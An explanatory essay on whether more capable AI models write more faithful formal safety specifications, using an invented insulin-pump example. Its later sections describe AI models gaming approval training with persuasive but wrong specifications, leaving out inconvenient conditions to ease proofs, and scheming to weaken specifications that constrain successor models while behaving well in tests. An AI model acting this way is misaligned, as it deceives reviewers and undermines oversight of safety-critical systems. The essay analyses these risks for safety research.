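# Do more capable AI models write better safety specifications?

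## What a safety specification is, and why no proof can show that it is the right one

A safety specification states what an AI system or a computer program must never do, in a language precise enough for a machine to check. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to prove how programs behave. Engineers have long written specifications by hand for robots, drones and medical devices. AI models now write them too, and some researchers hope to establish that powerful AI systems are safe by proving that they meet their specifications. Such a proof is only as useful as the specification, so it matters whether more capable models write better ones.

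### From a request to a proof

A requirement states what somebody wants in ordinary language, such as "sort this list". A formal specification restates the requirement in a notation with what the glossary of *Software is infrastructure* (2025) calls a formal syntax and semantics. The syntax is a fixed set of rules for which strings of symbols count as sentences, and the semantics gives each sentence a fixed mathematical meaning. A program's specification usually consists of a precondition, which describes the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which describes which outputs are right for each input. Programmers can write both next to the code in languages built for the purpose, such as Dafny, or Verus, which works on programs written in Rust.

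A verifier is a program that checks a proof that the code meets the specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) contrasts this with testing. Tests try a program on finitely many inputs, so a program that passes them all may still fail on another input, while a proof covers every input. But the verifier receives only the code, the specification and the proof, not the requirement.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, show what can go wrong with the request to sort a list. Suppose the specification demands that the output be in increasing order:

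out[i] ≤ out[j] for all positions i < j

A program that sorts its input meets this specification, but so does a program that discards its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. The verifier correctly accepts both. The specification is missing a second clause, which would require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

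The gap is obvious once somebody points it out, but people may not notice it unprompted. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that lists the elements common to two arrays. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and no element to occur twice. It did not require every shared element to appear in the result, so here too the empty list passes. Replacing a single "if" with "if and only if" fixes it. One small program and one old model cannot show how often this happens, but the example does show that experts can approve a specification with this gap.

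The verifier doesn't detect the mismatch either. Amster and colleagues' test collection includes 182 Dafny entries in which someone deliberately damaged either the requirement or the specification so that the two no longer match. All 182 still pass verification, but the makers of the underlying collection selected them because they pass, so the figure doesn't measure how common such mismatches are in practice.

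### Faithful, too weak, too strong

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, give the definition that the rest of the subject needs. Treat a behaviour as a pair (x, y): the program receives x and returns y. Let I be the set of pairs that the requester means to allow, and F the set of pairs that the formal specification allows. The specification is faithful when

F = I

A specification is too weak when F contains a pair that is not in I, so that it allows something the requester meant to forbid. It is too strong when I contains a pair that is not in F, so that it forbids something the requester meant to allow. The same specification can be both too weak and too strong.

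Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted array, or return −1 if the number is absent. Take the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from zero, the first 20 is at position 1. A specification that requires only that the returned position hold a 20 is too weak, because it also allows position 3. A specification that does not allow −1 is too strong, because it rejects the correct answer when the program searches for 24.

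A specification that is too weak is usually worse for safety than one that is too strong. It may let an incorrect program verify with the same success message a correct program would produce, so nobody gets a signal that something is wrong. If the specification is too strong, a correct program fails to verify, and somebody has a reason to look into it.

A precondition that looks stricter can remove protection from the inputs that need it. Suppose the search program's precondition requires every element to be strictly larger than the one before. The array above, with its three 20s, is then no longer a valid input. Agarwal and colleagues count this as rejecting too much, since pairs that belong in F are missing from it. In practice, the effect is closer to accepting too much, because the proof no longer covers arrays with repeated elements, and the program can do anything with them and still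 be certified.

The literature has no settled names for the two faults. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification that allows too much "unsound". Lahiri calls this fault incompleteness and uses "sound" for specifications that reject no valid program. The terms "too weak" and "too strong" avoid this confusion. The specifications that cause the most trouble are "subtly wrong", meaning that they are well formed and read as correct but are not faithful.

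### Verification and validation

Software engineers have used the words "verification" and "validation" for this difference since the 1980s. In 1984, Barry Boehm framed them as questions about "building the product right" (verification) and "building the right product" (validation), as quoted in *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026). In an explanation drafted for NASA in the 1990s and reprinted in *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), Easterbrook says that verification checks the software against the specification, while validation checks the specification against what the customer needs. He describes verification as relatively objective, because it requires no judgement if the documents are precise enough, and validation as extremely subjective.

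A proof does not seem able to make validation objective too, because it connects formal statements with other formal statements, and what a person wants is not a formal statement. The requester could write the intention down in logic and prove the specification equivalent to that, but the new statement would itself be a specification, and someone would still have to judge whether it is faithful to the intention. The regress ends only when somebody compares a formal statement with what they want and judges that it fits. Lahiri makes the same point, writing that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness.

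Even rejecting the empty list depends on such a judgement. Logic can show that the empty list satisfies the increasing-order specification, but it can't show that nobody who asks for a sorted list wants an empty one, because that is a fact about people. The need for judgement is clearer when the request is ambiguous. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, with a single copy of each number, while another expects 1, 3, 4, with the repeated number removed entirely. Each reading can be formally specified, and a program proved correct against either specification would be wrong for one of the two users.

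Requests about the physical world bring in a further difficulty, which Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, analysed with the example of a lift. The requirement is that the car stop at the floor. The controlling program has no direct hold on the car; it can read a sensor in the shaft and switch a motor. Jackson therefore separates the requirement R, a condition on the world, from the specification S, a condition only on what the machine senses and controls. (His use of "specification" is narrower than the usual one, which also covers formal statements about the world.) Between the two stand assumptions about the environment, E, and the engineer has to show that

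E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from E and S together. In the lift, the sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches short of the floor. The program cuts the motor, the car coasts another 8 inches, and it stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. Now let the brake wear until the car coasts 12 inches. It stops 3.75 inches above the floor, and the program still meets S to the letter. No proof about the program could have caught this, because the false statement was in E.

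### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for using specifications in AI safety has the same structure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a family of approaches with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The strongest form of guarantee is a formal proof. Other forms are an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a limit as computation increases.

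The definition includes a world model because whether a system's output harms anyone depends on what happens after it leaves the system. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without a world model, a verifier can establish only relations between the system's inputs and outputs, such as that it never sends a particular command in response to a particular message. The definition therefore requires the world model to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification.

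A proof that a system satisfies its specification holds only relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this limitation in a simple case. Suppose that a valid proof covers n steps and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The proof then supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system will satisfy the specification in reality. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand.

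This calculation assumes that the specification is faithful. No corresponding formula lowers the guarantee to account for the chance that it isn't, and a specification that allows the wrong thing allows it at every step, however good the world model is.

The verifier is much easier to trust than the other two components. Finding a proof may be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. People therefore need to understand only the checker, not the AI system or the proof. The world model and the specification have no such shortcut, because somebody has to compare the model with the world and the specification with what people want.

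Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining specifications on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context). At level 5, AI writes the specification in parts and humans audit each part. They expect progress in AI to make good specifications easier to produce, but they concede that no formula settles the borderline cases of a word like "harmful". They count collision avoidance in robotics and medical device software among the more practicable cases, where engineers already routinely write safety specifications.

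### An insulin pump

A medical device is therefore a favourable test case. The following example is invented and uses simplified assumptions about sensors and insulin. A hospital asks for an insulin pump that never gives a dose that takes the patient's blood glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The pump receives readings from a glucose sensor, which lag some minutes behind the patient's actual blood glucose, and a dose goes on lowering glucose for hours afterwards.

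An AI model turns the request into this specification:

for every time t: if dose(t) > 0, then reading(t) ≥ 70

The specification has the right drug, the right threshold and the right "never", but it is both too weak and too strong because the sensor lags behind the patient's actual glucose. When glucose is falling, the sensor may show 90 when the actual value is already 80. If the pump then delivers a dose that lowers glucose by 30, the patient will be at 50 two hours later, even though the pump followed the specification, because the reading was above 70 when it delivered the dose. When glucose is rising, the sensor may show 68 when the actual value is 75, and the specification then forbids a tiny dose that would have done no harm.

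A better candidate constrains the glucose itself over the whole period H during which a dose acts:

for every time t: if dose(t) > 0, then glucose(u) ≥ 70 at every time u from t to t + H

The pump neither measures nor directly controls glucose(u). Proving anything about glucose(u) requires a world model that links readings and doses to later glucose, and an error in that model, such as an H that is too short, would bring the danger back. The first version mentions only quantities inside the pump, so it needs no world model and is easier to prove. An engineer under pressure to finish a proof therefore has good reason to prefer it.

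Even the better version forbids any dose when a patient's glucose is going to drop below 70 whether or not the pump acts, although the dose would not cause the drop below the limit. Whether the hospital wants that much caution is unclear from the request, so the hospital would have to decide. A pump that never delivers insulin also satisfies both formulas, just as the empty list satisfied the sorting specification. This is not a fault in the safety specification, because the request covered only what the pump must not do. The requirement that the pump treat the patient needs its own specification.

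The author model is the AI model that writes the specification, and the reviewer is the person or model that decides whether to accept it. A more capable author model might account for the lag and the delayed action, and write the second formula where a weaker one writes the first. But when it does make a mistake, the error might be much harder to see than this one, in a specification that reads better. Does a more capable author model write unfaithful specifications less often? And when it does write one, is the reviewer more likely to accept it?

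## The case that better understanding gives more faithful specifications

The insulin pump's first specification went wrong because its author didn't account for the sensor's lag or how long insulin acts, neither of which the request mentioned. Its logic was sound. The case for having capable models write specifications starts from mistakes like this. If most unfaithful specifications come from not knowing what the requester has in mind or the conditions the system will run in, a model that knows more about both should write fewer of them.

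*Generative AI for Specifications*, a proposal from the formal verification company Galois, lists what a specification must do, starting with capturing requirements that are "often contradictory, unclear, or unwritten". Galois argues that pure optimisation or logical deduction cannot solve many of the problems on the list. A solver can detect that two requirements contradict each other, but it has no basis for judging which one the requester would give up. A language model has at least some basis, because it has learned from a great deal of text in which people explain what they want and why.

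Safety knowledge is also scattered. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists regulations, safety cases, operating procedures, incident reports, domain expertise and implicit expectations among the sources of requirements. It proposes using foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, to connect these sources with formal statements. No engineer on the pump project is likely to have read every public incident report about insulin pumps, but a model's training data may include most of them.

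### What the proponents claim

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI progress to make good specifications easier to produce. They support this with three examples of what AI systems could do: suggest new specifications, criticise proposed ones, and generate cases in which two candidates differ. Their claim is about a process that involves people and several kinds of AI assistance. It could be true even if the models that write specifications never produced better first drafts, because better critics would find more of the errors.

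Lahiri reports that GPT-4's postconditions scored substantially higher than those of GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, both for accepting correct behaviour and for rejecting incorrect behaviour. He says this suggests that "specification quality scales with model capability", but three models, all from 2023 or earlier, are weak evidence for a scaling claim. He is more confident that language models can write specifications that encode real understanding of meaning and not only patterns of syntax. He calls the validation of specifications the central bottleneck and doesn't conclude that users can stop checking them.

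The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has backed a programme based on a similar expectation. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed that frontier models, the most capable ones available, help build mathematical models of the world and define quantitative safety criteria on top of them. These AI "copilots", at or near human level, would work with human experts, who would also supervise them. The programme originally planned to pay a dedicated team to develop the necessary AI capabilities. In an interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said it dropped that plan because every frontier model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations, and he now expected many of the capabilities to arrive without the programme's help.

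In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for this work went instead to tools, including some that help people write and audit specifications. The decision shows that the funder believes in the trend Dalrymple cites. It is weaker evidence that specifications are becoming more faithful, because that trend concerns the length of software tasks that models can complete.

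### How understanding could help with the pump

The most direct benefit is that a knowledgeable author model can supply conditions that the request leaves out. Suppose a model allows for insulin's delayed action and writes

for every time t: if dose(t) > 0, then reading(t) − fall(dose(t)) ≥ 70

where fall(d) is the total drop in glucose that a dose d causes. This is better than checking the reading alone, but it forgets earlier doses. Let the reading be 110 and let a dose lower glucose by 30. The predicted result is 80, so the pump may deliver the dose. Ten minutes later the reading has hardly moved, a second dose of the same size passes the same check, and the patient ends up at 50. A diabetes nurse would know to subtract the insulin that is still at work, and would probably not think to mention it in a request. An author model that has the nurse's knowledge can add the missing term without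 being told.

Knowledge of this sort can't settle what the requester has not said and other people would decide differently. The pump specification that looked ahead over the whole period H raised such a question, because it forbids a dose even when glucose would drop below 70 without it. Call that specification the strict rule. A causal rule would forbid only the doses that take a patient below 70 who would otherwise have stayed above it:

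for every time t: if dose(t) > 0, then at every time u from t to t + H, glucose(u) ≥ 70 or glucose₀(u) < 70

Here glucose₀(u) is what the patient's glucose would be at time u without the dose. The causal rule takes one of the forms that Ammann lists for safety specifications, a comparison with what would happen if the system did nothing.

A capable author model could notice that the request allows both readings and ask the hospital about a case where they differ, without mentioning logic. For example, it could describe a patient who has just exercised, whose glucose will fall to 65 without any insulin and to 64 with a very small dose, and ask whether the pump may deliver that dose. The strict rule forbids it and the causal rule allows it. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that uses the same technique for code. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs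 differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a small study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. The study tested programs, not specifications, but the technique carries over directly because two formulas that differ in meaning must differ on some behaviour, and a requester can often judge a behaviour more easily than a formula.

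The author model can also resolve an ambiguity itself instead of asking. *LTLGuard* (2026), which describes a method for translating requirements into temporal logic with small language models, counts handling ambiguity as part of correctness and requires the method to resolve wordings that have several valid formalisations. If the author model does this without telling the hospital, the specification will contain a decision the hospital never made. More knowledge improves the model's guess, but where hospitals differ, even the best guess will sometimes be wrong for this one.

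A model's breadth may help even an expert find edge cases. Chechik, Kang and colleagues, in *Specification Engineering*, report on a September 2025 seminar on specifications. One working group tried using language models to examine the assumptions behind safety-critical systems and found that the models can identify edge cases and failure scenarios that experts might overlook. The group recommended this use only for experts in the relevant domain, because others cannot properly evaluate the output.

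In the pump example, the patient who has exercised might receive a large dose instead of the very small one. The dose lowers glucose to 40, when it would otherwise have fallen to 65. The causal rule allows this because the patient would have been below 70 anyway. Whenever glucose is already going to be below the limit while a dose acts, the rule doesn't restrict how much insulin the pump may deliver. An author model that proposed this case would have found a dangerous weakness in a specification that looks more carefully thought out than the strict rule.

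The model must then be able to write down what it has worked out. Both rules need a quantifier over time ("at every time u from t to t + H"), and the causal rule also needs a comparison with a course of events that didn't happen. If the model instead wrote "at some time u" in the strict rule, the pump could deliver any dose to a patient whose glucose is above 70 at the moment of delivery. A syntax checker wouldn't catch the error, because the rule would still be well formed. Lahiri observed in March 2026 that language models still struggle with quantifiers and some other constructs that rich specifications use.

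There is some evidence of fluency in simpler settings. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts requirements from documents, discards those that can't be verified against the system model, and translates the rest into queries for UPPAAL SMC, a tool that uses simulation to estimate how likely a property is to hold. In three scenarios involving physical systems, the models captured the core functional intent and wrote valid queries with the correct meaning. Models that capture the core intent could still miss the peripheral conditions that decide whether the pump is safe.

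The formal language can also limit how faithful a specification is. The closest published work to the pump example is *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), in which language models formalise the requirements of haemodialysis machines and of a pump that patients use to give themselves painkillers. The method expresses requirements about time as conditions on the current state, because its logic is not a full temporal logic. An author model that can explain delayed insulin action might still have no direct way to write the strict rule in such a notation.

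The last mechanism is revision. Someone shows the author model the dose that takes the patient from 65 to 40, and the model repairs the causal rule. An obvious repair is to allow a dose below the limit only if it leaves glucose no lower than it would otherwise have been:

glucose(u) ≥ 70 or glucose(u) ≥ glucose₀(u)

But insulin lowers glucose, so no dose satisfies the second condition while it is acting, and the repaired rule is almost as restrictive as the strict one. A further revision allows a small margin m:

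glucose(u) ≥ 70 or glucose(u) ≥ glucose₀(u) − m

With m set to 2, the rule allows the very small dose (64 is at least 65 − 2) and forbids the large one. A capable model could plausibly get this far in a minute. It can also guess that the hospital doesn't want anybody at 40, but it can't work out m, which is a medical judgement the hospital has to supply.

The seminar also heard evidence that models handle this gradual refinement badly. Chechik and colleagues include the summary of a study in which Mauricio Castillo-Effen gave human designers and AI agents the same task of designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote well-formed artefacts but had trouble preserving context and managing uncertainty. They committed to details too early, and errors of meaning in one step spread to later ones. Their fluency made these failures harder to see. Castillo-Effen calls the results "specifictions",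 documents that resemble specifications without doing their job. The human designers kept reformulating the problem until its meaning had settled, and only then formalised it. The agents date from 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better, but the failures were in the abilities that the favourable case relies on.

### The argument as premises

Put together, the argument for a single specification runs as follows.

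1. The author model grasps what the requester means: given any behaviour, it can tell whether the requester would allow it.
2. The model can express that grasp in the formal language.
3. The model is disposed to do so: asked for a specification, it writes the one that matches its grasp and not some other one.
4. There is a determinate intent to grasp.
5. Therefore the specification is faithful.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows more or less by definition, because the formula then allows exactly the behaviours that the requester would allow. The dispute is therefore about the premises. The claim that more capable models write faithful specifications more often also requires that greater capability make some premises true more often without making others true less often.

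Capability most strongly supports the premise about expression. Formal languages have fixed rules, parsers and verifiers give instant feedback, and developers can train a model on that feedback without consulting a requester. A more capable model also knows more about insulin, sensors, hospitals and the way people phrase requests, which supports the premise about grasp up to a point. Castillo-Effen questions the common assumption that requirements contain the information needed to formalise them. A better model can fill in missing general knowledge, but however capable it is, it has to ask for or look up details specific to the requester, such as the margin m or the lag of the sensor this hospital has bought.

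There is also little direct evidence on how far the premise about understanding holds. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* assesses whether a formalisation is faithful to the intent only through indirect signals, such as whether the formulas are consistent with each other and whether the meaning survives translation back into ordinary language. It concedes that a formalisation can pass some of these checks and still miss part of what was meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, concludes that no current system can turn ambiguous requirements into verified and complete safety specifications across open-ended domains. More capable models could still write better specifications than less capable ones without reaching that standard.

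Capability alone doesn't support the premise that there is a determinate intent. If the hospital has never considered the patient who will drop below 70 anyway, there may be no fact about what it meant for a model to discover. The proponents' best reply is probably that the model can prompt the hospital to decide, but then the faithful specification comes from the conversation, not from the model's insight into the original request.

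Capability alone also doesn't support the premise about disposition, because a model can become much better at working out what a hospital wants without writing it down any more consistently. Ammann lists disposition among the programme's open questions, saying that how much help people can get from AI depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are".

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Treat the four premises as independent, ignore specifications that come out right by luck, and suppose that a weaker model grasps the intent in 80 per cent of cases and can express it in 80 per cent, while disposition and determinacy each hold in 95 per cent. Then

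0.80 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.58

so 58 per cent of its specifications are faithful. A stronger model that reaches 98 per cent on both grasp and expression gets to about 87 per cent, and a model that is perfect on both gets to about 90 per cent and no further. Disposition would have to fall from 95 to about 63 per cent to cancel the stronger model's whole gain. On these numbers the favourable case survives a moderate decline in disposition, though nothing guarantees that a decline would be moderate.

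### Understanding what someone wants and acting on it

The obvious objection is that a model, like a person, may understand what somebody else wants but be disposed to do something different. Dalrymple and colleagues accept the general point in their account of why AI safety is hard. They write that even if people specify an AI system's goals correctly, the system may not adopt them in the intended way, and that a system that maximises a reward based on human feedback might do so by taking control of the reward mechanism.

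In the pump's case, the failure could simply come from training. Suppose a developer trained the author model with a reward for every program with a finished proof. The model would explain the sensor's lag correctly if asked. But a specification that mentions only the reading is easier to prove, so the model has learned to write that one. More medical knowledge would not change this, because the model already knows about the lag and training rewards it for leaving the lag out.

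Proponents can reply that writing a specification is a bounded task. An agent that runs a pump affects a patient with every dose, whereas an author model only produces a text, which has no effect until somebody accepts it. People can read the text, test it on cases and compare it with a draft from another model. A specification written as a formula is open to inspection, which gives it an advantage over a reward model, which learns what people want from examples of their preferences. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, people typically cannot interpret the learned model, and the data usually fail to single out one underlying preference, even in unlimited quantity.

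*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues) suggests a stronger kind of boundedness for an AI system that finds proofs. The system would interact only with a theorem prover and train only on mathematics and computer science, so it would have no significant knowledge of the outside world and little opportunity to do harm. This restriction doesn't carry over to a system that writes safety specifications, because that system needs knowledge of the outside world. Apart from fluency, every mechanism that improved the insulin pump's specification depended on knowledge of patients, devices or hospitals.

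The remaining option is for people to inspect the specifications. Participants in the seminar's group on language models took much the same view. They wanted to use models as generators, explainers and collaborators but not as judges, and left validation and the choice between candidates to people. Ammann likewise says that people need to audit the specifications with particular care, because as AI takes over the proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions.

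The reply therefore doesn't show that capable models tend to write what they understand. It rests on a weaker premise, that if a model writes something else, somebody will notice before anyone relies on it. This is plausible for the pump's first specification, because a diabetes specialist who could read the formula would ask about the sensor's lag. It is less plausible for the causal rule, which is the more literal version of the hospital's request for a pump that never gives a dose that takes the patient below 70. A reviewer who compared the rule with the request line by line would find that they matched, and might well approve a pump that is allowed to give a patient at 65 a dose that takes them to 40.

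## The case that the same ability makes wrong specifications harder to reject

The favourable case depends on a reviewer who notices the author model's mistakes. The counterargument is that a more capable model's knowledge and fluency also make its wrong specifications more convincing, so the reviewer finds them harder to reject.

The insulin pump's first specification allows a dose whenever the sensor reading is at least 70. A diabetes specialist who sees only the formula would probably ask why it mentions the reading and not the patient's glucose. The author model might then explain that the rule refers to the reading because the pump has no other measure of glucose. It might add that the rule therefore covers every dose, that the proof needs no assumptions about the patient's physiology, and that the limit of 70 is the one in the request.

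All of this is true, but it leaves out the sensor's lag and the hours that insulin keeps acting. It also answers the specialist's question before she asks it, and presents the rule's main weakness, that the rule does not account for what happens in the patient's body, as an advantage. The specialist may feel the point is settled and approve a pump that can take a patient's glucose from 80 to 50.

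The model could have produced this explanation for three reasons. It may have overlooked the lag, its training may have rewarded explanations that reviewers like, or it may be trying to give the pump this gap. Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* draws the same distinctions by analogy with reviewing an employee's work. One employee makes mistakes without thinking about the review, another is mainly trying to get good performance reviews, and a third is trying to make the company fail. The essay is about AI systems that do alignment research, which is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, but the analogy fits specifications just as well. The three cases are easy to confuse because the reviewer may see the same text in all of them, but they rest on different assumptions, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

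### Errors that remain when the clumsy ones have gone

The most modest version of the counterargument assumes only that some mistakes are easier to spot than others, and that a more capable author removes the easy ones first. Formal languages make this likely, because software catches the clumsiest mistakes. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) notes that in TLA+, a language for specifying whole systems, the errors that parsers and type checkers miss surface only during verification or detailed expert review.

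A stronger author model can raise the miss rate, the share of unfaithful specifications that a reviewer accepts, even when the reviewer's ability stays the same. In an invented example, a reviewer catches 90 per cent of clumsy errors and 30 per cent of subtle ones. A weaker model writes 100 specifications, of which 30 contain a clumsy error and 10 a subtle one. The reviewer accepts 3 of the clumsy ones and 7 of the subtle ones, so the miss rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. A stronger model also writes 100, of which 2 contain a clumsy error and 8 a subtle one. The reviewer accepts about 6 of these 10, so the miss rate rises to about 60 per cent.

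But the reviewer also accepts fewer wrong specifications, about 6 instead of 10. Even a reviewer who stopped reading would accept only 10. If a better author only removes errors, this version of the argument can explain a rising miss rate but not a growing number of accepted mistakes. That number grows only if the stronger model also makes new errors or writes many more specifications.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI systems can produce far more work than people can, which means more errors in total and more pressure on reviewers to hurry. The paper also expects AI systems to make "alien mistakes", which don't resemble human ones. In its example, an AI doing research gives a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers are unlikely to look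 for this mistake because few human researchers would make it.

Mistakes that a human wouldn't make matter for specifications because reviewers take polish as a sign of understanding. An engineer who writes "at every time u from t to t + H" has almost certainly thought about insulin's delayed action. A model might write the phrase because specifications of this kind usually contain it, and then set H to ten minutes, which is too short to cover the delay. Carlsmith illustrates the general point with a police investigator who believes an alibi partly because the suspect would have struggled to invent so much consistent detail. The detail stops being good evidence if the suspect could have invented it easily.

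Some evidence suggests that the kinds of errors change as models improve. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) compared specifications by three models and found that stronger models wrote more valid syntax but also more complex specifications on which the checks were inconclusive. Some specifications let an incorrect program pass verification. In over half of these cases, the model had followed the program's mistake rather than merely written too weak a condition, and for GPT-5.5 the share was 82 per cent. A reviewer who compares such a specification with the program will find that they agree. However, these cases were much rarer than failed verifications, and a larger share of the errors doesn't necessarily mean a larger number.

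The reviewer may also become less careful. Someone who has found nothing wrong in fifty specifications will probably read the next one faster. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post on handing safety research over to AI, warns that the handover might seem fine at first and that "it would be easy to get complacent", even though people are already poor at catching errors in what models write.

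On this version, greater capability should lower the error rate (the share of the author model's specifications that are not faithful) and raise the miss rate. The remaining errors should concern conditions missing from both the request and the formula. Because these errors are not tailored to the reviewer's weaknesses, a rested expert with enough time should still find many of them. The remedy is therefore to improve reviewing by giving each reviewer fewer specifications, providing concrete cases to judge alongside the formula, and occasionally including a specification with a known fault so that reviewers get used to finding something.

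### Training on approval

Approval training trains a model on reviewers' judgements of its output rather than on independently established correctness. If reviewers systematically prefer some kinds of wrong specification to faithful ones, approval training will make those kinds more common, even if the model doesn't identify them as wrong.

Suppose a model writes three kinds of draft for the pump, equally often. Faithful drafts contain an unfamiliar model of glucose and admit that H is uncertain, and reviewers approve 60 per cent of them. They approve 10 per cent of drafts with an obvious mistake, and 80 per cent of drafts that pair the sensor-reading rule with the tidy explanation. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind by its approval rate, and then rescales the three so that they add up to 100 per cent. The figures are invented, but the pattern follows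 from the assumptions:

| Rounds of training | Faithful | Obvious mistake | Tidy but wrong | Approved by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 7% | 53% | 67% |
| 2 | 36% | 1% | 63% | 72% |
| 3 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 74% |

The first round helps because it nearly eliminates the obvious mistakes. After that, tidy drafts increasingly replace faithful ones, while the approval rate keeps rising. A developer who watched only the approval rate would think training was still working.

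Bowkis and colleagues make this argument most explicitly. They argue that training on human feedback concentrates a model's errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that continued training could make these errors increasingly hard to spot. They expect the problem in "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their paper is about alignment research, and they class proving a mathematical result as a "crisp" task. Verified software therefore involves both kinds of task, because the proof is crisp but deciding whether a specification is faithful can be fuzzy. Carlsmith uses the word "sycophancy" for output that plays to its evaluator's biases and flaws. There is experimental evidence for the effect outside specifications. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen,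 Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training models for human approval raised approval but barely raised correctness.

If this version is right, the miss rate should depend on a model's training as well as its capability. When two models are equally capable, reviewers should accept wrong specifications more often from the one with more approval training. Reviewers whose habits differ from those of the people who supplied the training judgements should catch more of these wrong specifications. Capability still matters because a more capable model can probably learn what reviewers like from fewer examples.

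The obvious remedy is to reward correctness. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did much of this for programming problems in *AuXSpec*, where they trained two open models to write specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Each specification has a postcondition in two forms, one that states which outputs are right and one that a computer can run. The computer runs the second form on test cases that include deliberately wrong outputs. The right answers come from reference solutions, so a persuasive explanation has no effect on this part of the reward. In four attempts, the larger model produced at least one acceptable specification for 14.3 per cent of the test problems before training and 84.3 per cent after. On a single attempt, the trained model reached 65.7 per cent, against 57.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5, the best frontier model in the comparison.

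This reward still creates some pressure to please a reviewer, because the final quality check is the judgement of another language model. A specification that passes every test but fails this check earns 0.4, and one that passes everything can earn 1. The judge must back any objection with concrete values, which probably makes it harder for a specification to pass on polish alone. When two of the researchers reviewed 100 accepted specifications by hand, they confirmed 90. All the errors were in the precondition, where a mistake can leave inputs unprotected.

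Safety specifications also lack reference solutions. A person has to decide whether the pump may give a very small dose to the patient who has just exercised, and the reward is only as accurate as that decision. Training on such decisions about single cases would still be better than training on approval of whole specifications.

Where nobody can supply reliable answers, one of the two options Bowkis and colleagues see is to train the model on tasks that people can check and rely on the training to generalise to tasks that they can't. But then nobody can directly measure whether the training has generalised. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its successes, which are on tasks that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

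The other way, scalable oversight, uses AI systems to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, and others proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. In the same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed building up strong judgements from many easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that either is enough yet, partly because some of the smaller questions will still call for difficult judgement. In the pump example, a specialist can say whether the sensor lags and how long the insulin acts, but it is much harder to say whether the list of such questions is complete. The sensor-reading rule got through because a question was missing.

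### A model with aims of its own

The most worrying version assumes much more about the model, which must have goals beyond the task, understand what the specification is for, recognise which gap in it would serve those goals, and keep quiet about that gap. Bowkis and colleagues call a model that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective a scheming model. They set sabotage aside to show that misleading safety assessments could arise without it.

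This concern is more plausible for a specification that will constrain another AI model than for one that governs an insulin pump. The model writing it might prefer the other model, perhaps its own successor, to have more freedom. Honest mistakes would make the specification sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong, whereas a model with this preference would make it too weak in one particular respect.

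Capability should therefore have a less regular effect here than in the other versions. Models that can't plan in this way don't cause this problem. Once they can, their specifications may be excellent in general and wrong only where it matters to them, so a low error rate on ordinary work would be weak evidence about the most important specifications. Carlsmith argues that the possibility of scheming calls for higher standards of evaluation. A model that only wants approval will reveal this in a test that rewards revealing it, whereas a saboteur has reason to behave well in the test too. He adds that human review in sciences such as physics and biology has generally not had to withstand much deliberate sabotage, so its good record offers limited reassurance that it would work against a saboteur.

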